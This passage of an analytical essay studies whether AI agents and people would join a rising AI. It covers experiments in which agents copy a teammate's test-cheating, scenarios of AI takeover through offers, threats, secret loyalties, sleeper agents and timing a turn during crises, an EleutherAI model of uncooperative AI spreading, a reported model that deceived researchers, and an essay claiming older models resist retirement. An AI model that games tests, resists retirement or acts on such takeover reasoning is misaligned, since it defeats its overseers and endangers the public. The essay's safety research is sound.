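Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The difference was smaller when Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

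The starting rate was probably 44% because agents had read in their instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that statement alone, compared with four of 68 given an empty record and no such statement. Agents were therefore responding to apparent permission from the grading system as well as to one another.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents a working method as well as permission. Copying a method is not bandwagoning, because an agent that uses a trick to pass a test gains nothing from others using it too.

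Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

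After three rounds, 12% of agents in the networks cheated when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% without warnings. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted. Honest agents may therefore have much less influence once a violation appears officially approved.

The habit lasted within a single conversation. When agents moved on to a different problem and the shared record was blank, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had not. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, so replacing the agents removed most of the effect in this case.

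Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. So one model's resistance in one setting is weak evidence about other versions or tasks.

### Stakes and identical agents

None of these experiments involved a struggle for power. The naming game comes closest to the coordination game between officers because agents did better by matching one another. But, as in the human version, nobody punished those who switched late. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups gained nothing by joining the majority. They conformed, which could help a bandwagon grow, but this does not show that they would join a side because they expected it to win.

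Adding consequences to the agents' choices could change the results considerably. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) finds that a large apparent preference for an agent's own group came mostly from a task in which agents gave up nothing by favouring their group. When agents could choose between a generous outsider and a stingy member of their own group, 11 models sided with the outsider, while the four smallest sided with their group. More capable agents might judge a would-be ruler by its past conduct as well as its number of supporters.

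Training could also give agents a much stronger bias against helping with a takeover than any they have on disputed political questions. In De Marzo and colleagues' equation, a strong enough bias removes the second stable state, so the group returns to refusing once the pressure ends. But the faulty-test experiments show that an explicit prohibition does not always produce such a bias. An agent might also fail to recognise a bid for power if it came as a series of ordinary tasks that other agents had already accepted.

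The groups in these experiments also consisted largely of copies of one model, apart from the agents researchers had planted. Copies vary much less than officers in an army do, so information that persuades one agent is likely to persuade many. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, people have different thresholds for joining a riot, and one missing threshold can stop it from spreading. A mixed population of AI agents might contain more holdouts, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments. But De Marzo and colleagues found that most models leaned the same way on the same questions, especially models from the same family. Using several models may therefore provide less independence than one would expect from their number.

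## Scenario arguments: whether people and institutions would side with a rising AI

An AI's bid for power might also depend on people. Until machines can run power stations, factories and armies by themselves, the AI needs people to keep its computers working and not switch them off. No government has yet faced an AI that was openly trying to replace it, so arguments about what people would do start from their incentives.

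### What a rising AI could offer and threaten

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman makes the fullest early case that people would go along with a rising AI. He imagines AI systems that have escaped their developers' control and act together, but they run on computers that people could still destroy. These systems might do better to wait until people had built a large robot workforce that the systems could then take over. But while they waited, they might be discovered or replaced by a newer generation of AI, so some might move early and look for human allies.

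Shulman expects a rising AI to find allies among people who already resent those in power, as Cortés did among the enemies of the Aztecs. A powerful newcomer can become a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Factions that would never accept one another's leaders might unite behind an outsider.

States that lag behind in AI have a different reason to consider siding with a rising AI. The AI could offer them its capabilities in return for workers and physical infrastructure. Shulman thinks those capabilities might be worth "as much as the planet". If a state refused, its rivals might grow too strong for it to resist. A state could test some of the technology at once, so it would not have to take the whole bargain on trust.

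The AI could also make threats. If it could kill a large part of a country's population, the government would hesitate to attack its data centres. If it visibly spared those who surrendered, surrender would look safer than resistance. It could give individual leaders the same choice, and they might fear for their own lives as well as for their countries.

Each government would also worry that another might accept the AI's offer first. Refusing achieves little if a rival then supplies what the AI needs and gets the technology in return. Shulman adds that the AI might need few allies if it could quickly make them too strong to attack. He gives persuasion a smaller role because people often resist propaganda, which is no "magic weapon".

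Only some of these incentives produce bandwagoning. A lagging state that accepts an AI's help against a stronger rival is balancing, as the Tlaxcalans were, and it may accept partly because the AI still looks weak enough to manage. Discontented factions do much the same within a country. Threats and the fear of being late are more likely to cause a rush to join the winner, because both grow stronger as other people give in. An AI could therefore gain its first allies from existing rivalries without setting off a rush, which would leave it in a long contest.

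### Rivals who help an AI by competing

Later accounts give rivalry between people a larger role. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, American officials give a misaligned AI more and more authority, partly because they fear falling behind China. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He worries that China could steal such a system while it was still improving, and that American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

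Nobody in these scenarios has to choose the AI's side. An ambitious politician or general might also use an AI to seize power for himself. Most people would oppose the plan, so he would have few people he could trust to check what the AI was doing. Soldiers and officials might then rush to join him as the winner, even though he was not really in control.

The danger of fearing a rival depends on what a state expects to gain if it alone accepts the AI's offer. Suppose two lagging states, A and B, each receive an offer. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

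| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A accepts** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states refuse the deal, neither gains by accepting alone, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If both accept, neither gains by refusing alone. Accepting is the better choice for a state only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to accept. Assurances between the two governments that they will refuse could therefore keep both out of the deal.

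If accepting alone is worth 4 instead of 2, each state does better by accepting, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 although both could have had 3. Assurances no longer help unless somebody can enforce them. A government that expects the AI to betray it eventually might see the game in the table, while one that thinks mainly about next year's military balance might see the prisoner's dilemma.

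Relations between the great powers affect both games. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. But according to Patel's summary, they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a good outcome requires a global treaty.

### Whether people would believe the promises

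An AI that will soon need no humans faces the commitment problem in an extreme form, because its helpers could do nothing if it broke its word. Patel raised a version of this objection with Shulman, suggesting that governments would realise the AI's real aim was to take over and might accept terrible losses rather than give up all their power.

Shulman replied that a leader under threat would weigh the promise against the prospect of immediate death. Even an uncertain promise may then be worth accepting, especially if surrender leaves time to catch up. The AI would also give up little by treating people well, so its promise would be "not totally unbelievable".

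How believable the promise must be depends on the chance that resistance would succeed. Suppose a leader values defeating the AI at 1, good treatment under its rule at 0.5, and death or betrayal at 0. If resistance has a 40% chance of success, the leader should surrender only if more than 80% sure that the AI will keep its promise. If resistance has a 5% chance, the leader needs to be only a little over 10% sure. If the chance is above 50%, the leader should resist even if certain that the AI would keep its promise.

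Shulman's reply therefore works best late in a struggle. Each surrender reduces everyone else's chance of resisting successfully, so the AI needs less credibility as it gains followers. Early on, when resistance still looks promising, it has to rely more on payments that people can check immediately.

In Myerson's example, a ruler is tempted to cheat the captains because paying them takes most of the revenue. An AI with enormous resources would have less to gain by breaking its promise to its helpers, but this gives it no positive reason to be generous. Its generosity would depend on its values, which its helpers could not easily check. They might judge by the AI assistants they already use. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice.

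A government with working courts could also offer protection or resources to an AI system that exposed a plot, and its promises might be more believable than those of plotters who were already breaking the law. But the government would have to be willing to provide them, and an AI that hoped for a large share of all future resources might consider the offer small.

### Whether people would unite against it

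Officers in a coup usually expect some of their own people to be better off whichever side wins, but an AI takeover could be bad for almost everyone. People would therefore have a stronger common interest in stopping it than the factions in most civil wars have. Patel hoped that even China and Russia would refuse to trade with a misaligned AI. Shulman answered that "one might hope that" but expected the AI to have many arguments, including that it wasn't hostile to humanity.

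Past cases also give little reason to expect that a common danger will unite people. Qin's rivals had good reason to stand together but still made separate deals. The Tlaxcalans did not treat the Spaniards as a common enemy of all native peoples. People can unite against an outsider only if they recognise it as the main threat, and an AI might pose as a human organisation or work through a human leader.

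Patel himself gave Lyndon Johnson as an example of political deception. Johnson spent decades convincing southern conservatives that he was their ally, and they helped his career. These supporters included experienced politicians who had known him for years. As president, he became one of the most important liberal reformers of the century.

Still, a shared dislike of rule by machines could strongly deter even opportunists who do not feel it, as long as they expect solidarity from others. Like the officers in Tokyo in 1936, someone tempted to help an AI would have to consider whether colleagues would obey, stay silent or arrest them. If opportunists stopped expecting solidarity, the deterrent could disappear quickly.

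### Warning signs

An AI that behaves badly before it is strong enough to win may turn people who had paid little attention into opponents. The cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led to an independent investigation. Patel's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), an interview with one of the investigators, is subtitled "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

Public concern could give governments more support for acting. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a December 2025 survey experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Citizens strongly supported regulation and generally preferred safety to innovation. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. An incident might bring more people to that view, but the comparison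 between groups does not show that it would.

Such warnings are less likely in Shulman's scenario. If the AI controls the software that people use to monitor it, they may receive good news until the AI is ready to act. Competition can also lead people to explain away the signs they do see.

A visible attack shows that the AI is hostile, which gives people a reason to resist, but it may also show that the AI is strong, which gives them a reason to submit. A contained incident such as the one at Hugging Face mostly encourages resistance. A successful attack on a government could encourage submission, especially if everybody saw it at once.

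### A general, a minister, a cloud company and a lagging state

The conditions for a rush to the winner apply differently to different followers. The table covers the case of an AI that still needs people but might later do without them.

| | Credible reward | Penalty for being late | Knowledge of who is winning | How long the AI needs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | Weak, since rank and safety depend on a later promise | High if other commanders have already joined | Good about nearby units, poor about distant ones | Until machines can replace soldiers |
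| **Minister** | Better results and more popularity could come at once | Low until colleagues start to change sides | Poor if briefings come from the AI | While officials and the public obey legal orders |
| **Cloud company** | Strong if the customer pays in advance | Competitors may take the business | Good about its own machines, poor about the struggle | Until the AI controls enough computers elsewhere |
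| **Lagging state** | Strong for technology, weak for later independence | High if a rival gets the technology first | Poor if the AI negotiates in secret | Until the AI has its own factories and workforce |

The general's position most resembles that of an officer in a coup, and the AI's promises are weakest in his case. He also needs his soldiers to follow him, so a general who would happily serve an AI gains nothing by announcing it if they would arrest him. He becomes much more dangerous once other commanders have joined the AI and his soldiers expect it to win.

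A minister might hand power to an AI without thinking of it as taking sides. In 2025 Albania's government appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, which Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* described as the world's first such appointment. The government can still abolish the post. The example shows that officials may give an AI a formal role for ordinary political reasons, long before anyone has to judge who would win a struggle for power.

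A cloud company, which rents out computing power, can also help without expecting the AI to win. It may not know who its customer is. If it finds out, it has an unusual power to stop the AI by shutting down the machines, which makes it an obvious target for threats and payments. Its managers would also have to consider that they could be prosecuted if the AI lost.

The lagging state has the strongest reasons to deal with the AI early. It can test the technology it receives, it fears being left behind, and it may think it can control a partner that depends on its territory. But it risks its independence if its partner becomes the strongest power, as Waltz warned, so its leaders have reason to limit their help even as they accept the technology.

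The company and the state, then, can cooperate with the AI for immediate benefits without trusting it or believing that it will rule. The general comes closest to joining an expected winner but has the least reliable reward. Scattered cooperation is therefore easier to explain than a sudden rush to the AI's side, at least while the AI still looks likely to lose.

### Trust in AI and trust in officials

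The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public views of AI, ran seven rounds of surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In *How the World Lives with AI*, it reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% think an AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives.

*More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the answers behind the 58% figure, from a round with about 1,050 participants. 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% said the same of elected officials. Participants answered about each separately rather than choosing between them, so the results imply that between 30% and 58% trusted their chatbot but not elected officials.

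The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. If an AI turned against its developer, some users might side with the AI, but they might also listen to a doctor or scientist who warned them about it.

Few people seem willing to let AI make the final decision. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that almost 40% of participants thought an AI would weigh their interests more fairly than a person would in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% preferred a person. But only 3.7% would let AI make the choice. In the United States, YouGov (2026) found that 23% of adult citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions,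 while 64% trusted it not much or not at all.

Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a poll of 1,496 likely US voters under 40, found much more support for rule by AI. If AI continued to improve, 41% would support giving an advanced system authority over most public policy, and 49% would oppose it. For control of the world's largest militaries, the figures were 35% and 56%.

The wording probably raised these numbers. Before asking about policy, the pollsters told people that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians. They also described AI control of the military as having the "express purpose" of reducing deaths in war. The poll therefore measured support for replacing unpopular leaders with a benevolent AI, which is close to what a misaligned AI might claim to be. It does not show how many people would support an AI whose intentions they doubted.

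Some of the apparent trust in AI may be distrust of government. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust information from federal agencies fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. This distrust matters to Shulman's argument because a discontented faction does not have to admire the AI to use it against the authorities.

Elections offer a small test of whether people act on such opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions. But in Tama, a Japanese city of about 150,000 people, support for a candidate's proposed "AI mayor" fell in later elections, to only 516 votes in 2022. Local elections depend on many things besides attitudes to AI, so this is only weak evidence that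 people become more cautious when the choice is real.

### Campaigns to keep retired models

Some users have publicly taken a model's side against the company that made it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the older model within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Users who complained of losing their choice of model were more likely to describe the issue as one of rights.

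The campaign later grew but achieved less. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship. This figure is approximate because Wu used an AI model to classify the posts and has done only preliminary checks of its accuracy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite the protests.

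By October some supporters were asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (量子位, 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*). Users could then run the model without the company, and the release would be harder to reverse because nobody could recall every copy. In Wu's data, users had already asked for long-term preservation or independent use in 976 posts.

GPT-4o's supporters backed a model that was being replaced, and most apparently did so because they valued it, so they were not bandwagoning. They resemble the Shah's sincere supporters more than the officials who joined his successors. In a struggle for power, such people could form a committed minority that gives an AI its first support and makes others more willing to join.

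Users have also become attached to other models. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar complaints from users in November. Other supporters object on the models' behalf. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that many older Claude models are averse to their own retirement and that ignoring this is disrespectful to them.

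*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern when attachment leads users to oppose a model's retirement. The campaigns somewhat support this worry, since OpenAI reversed its decision once. But the protesters were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and they mostly wanted a familiar product or better treatment from a company. Their posts are little evidence of whether they would help an AI that openly threatened other people.

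### Why early resistance tells little

Institutions and employees mostly pushed back against dangerous AI behaviour in 2026. In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. In October CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents.

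In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Wu notes that signatories had to verify their employment with a company email address or other proof. Their signatures therefore showed colleagues and officials that people inside the companies were concerned.

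All this is evidence that people resist AI systems when resistance is fairly safe. OpenAI gave up a release planned for October but was already introducing GPT-6.2 in November. The Commission was investigating companies that had to answer its subpoenas. No AI was promising to reward the officials or threatening to punish them if it won.

Suppose half of a government's officials would never help a misaligned AI, while the other half would join any side with a better than even chance of winning. If the AI appears to have a 1% chance, all of them resist, so watching them for years would not reveal how many belong to each group. If its chance rises to 60%, half of them change sides, which may raise its chance further. Similarly, Ghana's Supreme Court judges served under Nkrumah but swore allegiance to his opponents two days after the coup began, so their earlier service was not a useful guide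 to what they would do.

Early support for a rising AI is more informative than early resistance because people who only follow winners have no reason to back an AI that looks weak. For the same reason, refusals would be more informative if they came when an AI seemed likely to win and refusing would hurt the people who did it. Nobody has such evidence yet, and experiments with small payments can provide only part of it.

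Early resistance can still affect what happens later, even though it doesn't reveal who would hold firm. It gives people time to reduce what opportunists would gain by siding with an AI and to limit their chances to help it. For example, if several people in different organisations can each shut down a data centre, the AI would have to win over or stop all of them, including any who would never change sides.

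## Scenario arguments: when AI systems replace human followers

Coups are coordination games because plotters need the help of people who can refuse. If machines do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a plotter may not need those people, and their expectations of one another may no longer matter. The comparison between coups and a rising AI therefore holds only while people do this work. Similarly, staff who can shut down a data centre can check an AI only while humans hold those jobs.

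*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy institute Forethought, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political planning, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. The report argues that soldiers in established democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robot soldiers would have neither that loyalty nor that expectation unless someone built them in.

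### Who could still refuse

A leader could openly insist that an institution's AI systems obey him above everyone else. For example, a head of state who commands the armed forces could argue that military robots should follow his orders, and officials might rush the decision under threat of war. Once the robots are in service, a coup no longer needs soldiers' agreement, so the legislators, judges and officials who approve the systems have to act earlier, while a coup is only a possibility. An official who resigns over the wording of a contract gives up a job to avert a danger that may never arise, and may hope that a colleague will object instead. This makes refusal harder to organise, although a public dispute at least gives opponents time.

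A secret loyalty takes away that time. A chief executive could replace a company's engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until it reached systems that the army bought. People who never heard about the order couldn't refuse it, so only those who test the systems could intervene, and only if their tests were good enough. Forethought notes that researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the report, Davidson thought that a company would find it very hard to get away with this using the AI of the time. Someone might discover the loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy.

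Exclusive access to the most capable AI reduces the number of helpers a plotter needs. A small group could hack robots that the army already uses, or design and manufacture weapons without workers who might report the project. Everyone else could still refuse to help, but refusing would do less to stop the plot.

| | Whose refusal stops mattering | Who could still stop the plot |
|---|---|---|
| **Open loyalty to one leader** | Soldiers and officials whom machines replace | People who approve the systems, before they enter service |
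| **Secret loyalty** | Also the people who approve the systems, if they suspect nothing | Auditors, and any engineers the company still employs |
| **Exclusive access** | Weapons workers, hackers and advisers | Rivals with comparable AI, and officials who learn of the project early |

Davidson argues in the interview that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of military systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The sixty paratroopers in Dahomey relied on the same inaction. Training military AI to stay out of political disputes might therefore help a plotter. Training it to defend the legal government would require it to judge which government is legal when the authorities disagree.

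AI could also help with an old-fashioned coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the army supports the coup. This would be a faster way of "making a fact" than seizing a radio station, but it might be less effective, because a message that each officer received privately might not become common knowledge.

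Davidson also sees technical obstacles. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems to control different equipment, rather than identical robots running one program. Contractors and security staff would review these systems, and an AI that helped to design them might not be able to hide a reliable means of control in enough of them.

If a plot succeeded, its leader could be harder to remove than earlier coup leaders. Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that handed back power amid widespread dissatisfaction, because the country could not function well without people's cooperation. A ruler with enough capable AI systems could replace those people, and then the allies who had helped with the coup. In Myerson's model, captains can trust a leader because they have the power to bring him down, and these allies would lose that power.

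### A person using AI, or an AI using a person

In all these plans, a person gives the orders. An AI acting for itself would need many of the same positions, but it could not demand them by law, as a president might. It would have to gain them by seeming trustworthy, for example by serving a human plotter. According to Forethought, a coup that relied on AI systems only pretending to be loyal might well succeed until the systems seized power themselves.

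This danger could deter some plotters. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggests that an executive who gives an AI a secret loyalty should worry that it also has secret aims of its own. Someone who already has a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of helping an AI take over. Davidson is not convinced, because the company could have private tests that it had never trained the AI to pass. He also expects that a large research effort could build in a secret loyalty well before an AI could hide its own aims unaided.

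He concedes that a plotter would have to get the AI into the army faster than would otherwise be prudent, so a real fear of misalignment would help deter coups. But it would stop only the leaders who felt it, and those who went ahead would tend to be the ones who trusted their AI too much.

### Whether the game moves to the machines

When machines replace followers, they also take over the decision to obey or refuse. They face the coordination game that officers face in a coup only if each system's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A system that always obeys one person, or always refuses illegal orders, has no reason to predict what other systems will do. The outcome then depends on how many systems of each kind there are and what they control. The experiments on conformity and the spread of cheating did not test whether systems' choices depend on what they expect others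 to do.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. While people can still detect and replace a misbehaving system, its best way to gain influence is to be useful and look harmless. But as automation spreads, society reaches a point where it could not recover if many systems failed together. A system might then gain more by seizing influence during a breakdown than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects this "correlated automation failure" to begin in a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

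An AI system's incentive resembles that of an officer in the global game. Suppose a system gains 1 if it turns and people fail to recover, but loses 9 if they recover and shut it down. It should turn only if it thinks people are more than 90% likely to fail. Suppose also people can normally replace up to 20% of their systems at once, but only 5% during a war. If a fault disables 6% of the systems in peacetime, the others expect a recovery and keep working. If the same fault occurs during a war, they expect people to fail and turn too, which people could not have learned from years of good behaviour in peacetime.

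Some failures in Christiano's account could spread without any system predicting what others will do. One system's breakdown can put others in conditions they never met in training, and they may malfunction as a result. This resembles a spreading power cut more than bandwagoning. But a cascade of accidents could create the weakness that influence-seeking systems were waiting for. The account is a scenario without data, and its final step requires systems that seek influence, recognise the opportunity and expect enough others to act.

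### Copies and rivals

Near-identical AI systems may not need a cascade to join a coup together. Suppose an army has 100 AI systems, a coup needs 60 of them, and each has a 1% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 60 will join is practically zero. If they are copies that respond to the same message in the same way, there is a 1% chance that all 100 will join at once, without any system having to persuade another or wait to see who is winning.

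Using several suppliers reduces this risk. If five suppliers each provide 20 systems, and each supplier's systems have an independent 1% chance of joining as a group, the chance that at least three groups will join is about 1 in 100,000. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers for this reason, but warns that this will not help if they all use one company's AI to design their products. The same hidden loyalty or software flaw could then reach all five groups, and the risk could be close to 1% again.

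AI systems might also oppose one another. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, this would protect people only if one system had reason to fear the other. Suppose people have power 6 and two rival AI systems have 4 and 5. The weaker system then protects people, because the stronger one would remove it next. If both systems had power 4, they could safely remove people together.

Even this protection may not last. If the two unequal systems grow by the same proportion while people's power stays at 6, the stronger one has more than half of all power once it passes 30 and the weaker one passes 24, and it can then rule alone. AI systems might also be able to make promises that people cannot, for example by letting one another inspect their code. The weaker system could then join the stronger one safely and would no longer need people.

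### EleutherAI's model of a slow takeover

Uncooperative AI could also spread without any system deciding to join a side. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), led by David Johnston at the research group EleutherAI, divides the AI labour that builds new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct later systems. Uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative too.

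Four processes connect the pools. In *leakage*, people and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative AI. In *propagation*, uncooperative AI produces more uncooperative AI. *Monitoring* finds misbehaviour so that developers can fix it, and *evasion* hides it from them.

Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *h* the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, and *f* the share of misbehaviour that existing fixes cover. If people and cooperative AI leak at the same rate *L*, and *r* is the propagation rate, the uncooperative output before any fixes is

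*G* = *L*(1 − *u* + *h*) + *ru*.

Fixes intercept a share *f* of this. They destroy a fraction *d* of what they intercept and turn the rest into cooperative work, so total output is

*F* = 1 − *u* + *h* + *ru* − *dfG*.

The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new output:

*u*′ = γ[(1 − *f*)*G*/*F* − *u*].

The prime means the change in a quantity while AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, and γ measures how fast new systems replace old ones. Human labour is fixed, so it shrinks relative to AI labour, which gives *h*′ = −*h*.

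The remaining equations determine *f*. They track known problems that developers have not fixed (*b*), known problems that they have fixed (*s*), and everything that keeps problems hidden (*e*), all relative to the amount of AI labour:

*b*′ = *c*(1 − *u* + *h*)/*F* − (1 + ρ)*b*

*s*′ = ρ*b* − *s*

*e*′ = *q* + *vcu*/*F* − *e*

*f* = *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*).

Here *c* is the rate at which cooperative AI and people produce monitoring, and ρ is the speed of fixing. As AI grows, it also becomes harder to monitor, at rate *q*, even if no system is trying to hide. The constant *v* compares how much evasion a unit of uncooperative labour produces with how much monitoring a unit of cooperative labour produces.

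Company monitors and audits suggest that about 2.5% of AI behaviour is visibly uncooperative. EleutherAI assumes that these checks catch half of all uncooperative behaviour, so its model starts with an uncooperative share of 5%. Under the model's central settings (*L* = 0.062, *r* = 1, *d* = 0.7, γ = 1.75, ρ = 1.27 and *v* = 2, with *c* and *q* both close to 1), that share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk.

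| Change from the central settings | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| Half as much leakage from AI | Under 10% |
| Propagation about 30% less effective | Under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Fixing six times as fast | Under 10% |
| A different starting share, or less leakage from people | Still about 25% |
| Propagation 3–4% more effective | Full takeover |

Leakage from AI and propagation matter most. Faster fixing has limited value because developers can fix only what they have found. Even extremely fast fixing leaves about 8%.

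Such a small change in propagation matters because it removes the stable state at 25%, so the uncooperative share no longer needs a push to reach 100%. At the central settings, the long-run balance has its own tipping point at about 93%, past which the share would rise to 100% by itself. If the share somehow reached 50%, the uncooperative share of new output would be 49.2%, so the overall share would fall back towards 25%, but very slowly. If propagation is 4% more effective, the 49.2% becomes 50.1% and the overall share keeps rising.

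The feedback in the model comes from evasion, and no AI considers which side is winning. More uncooperative labour hides more misbehaviour, so fixes cover less of it and more survives into the next generation. The result can be total even if it develops gradually. Among simulated futures that passed 20%, the median did so when AI labour was ten times human labour, about 1.4 years after the two were equal. EleutherAI finds no single handover that decides the result.

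The model fits best while uncooperative AI is rare. It leaves out direct attacks on cooperative AI and any decision to spend more on safety after bad news. It also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour can propagate, although hardly any does. If only a tenth could, the share would settle at about 1.5%. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion essay, puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions because the two most important rates are so uncertain. The model's sensitivity to propagation is more informative than the 25% because it shows that how much misbehaviour can propagate is worth measuring.

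### Losing control without a contest

Control could also pass to AI without any system misbehaving. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how incentives could slowly erode human control. As EleutherAI notes, they stress that making AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. Governments and companies have had reason to serve people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent. That reason weakens as AI supplies more of what these institutions need.

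Each step may look sensible. A company that lets AI make its decisions can outcompete one that waits for human approval. A government that uses AI to assess benefit claims may save money and make fewer mistakes. Forethought draws a comparison with resource-rich countries, whose governments often become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

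The first part of Christiano's account is similar. AI helps people get what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what they want, such as less crime. As the systems become more capable, the gap between the two grows and becomes harder for people to notice. He calls this a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

These accounts describe a passive loss of control in which no one wins at any particular moment, so research on coups does little to explain them. But from outside, such a decline could look much like the approach to a tipping point, because in both cases AI takes on more work and mostly behaves well. The table lists observations that could help distinguish the two.

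| What people could observe | Gradual loss of control | Hidden approach to a tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| **A system believes it could seize power with others** | It behaves as usual | It may turn |
| **New audits of old models** | The models did roughly what their designers asked | Some were looking for a chance to act |
| **People take a task back from AI** | The cost rises steadily | It works until many systems resist together |
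| **A local breakdown** | Failures follow the known connections between systems | Unconnected systems also change their behaviour |

The first test would be the most direct, but a capable system might recognise it as a test. Audits of old models partly avoid this problem because newer methods may reveal what those models could hide from earlier methods. EleutherAI found that unchanged models tended to get higher misbehaviour scores as Anthropic used newer versions of an audit. This shows that earlier audits missed some misbehaviour, but not that any model was waiting for an opportunity.

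A sudden rise in uncooperative labour should be easier to see than a gradual one, which may leave no visible sign. In EleutherAI's model, a sudden rise causes a temporary increase in observed misbehaviour, because the new systems need time to get better at hiding it. The uncooperative share of labour stayed below 10% in only 35% of the simulated futures. That chance rose to 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, and fell to 29% if it was higher. These figures count misbehaviour that has already happened, so they would be of little use for judging the risk from systems that misbehave only when they expect to win.

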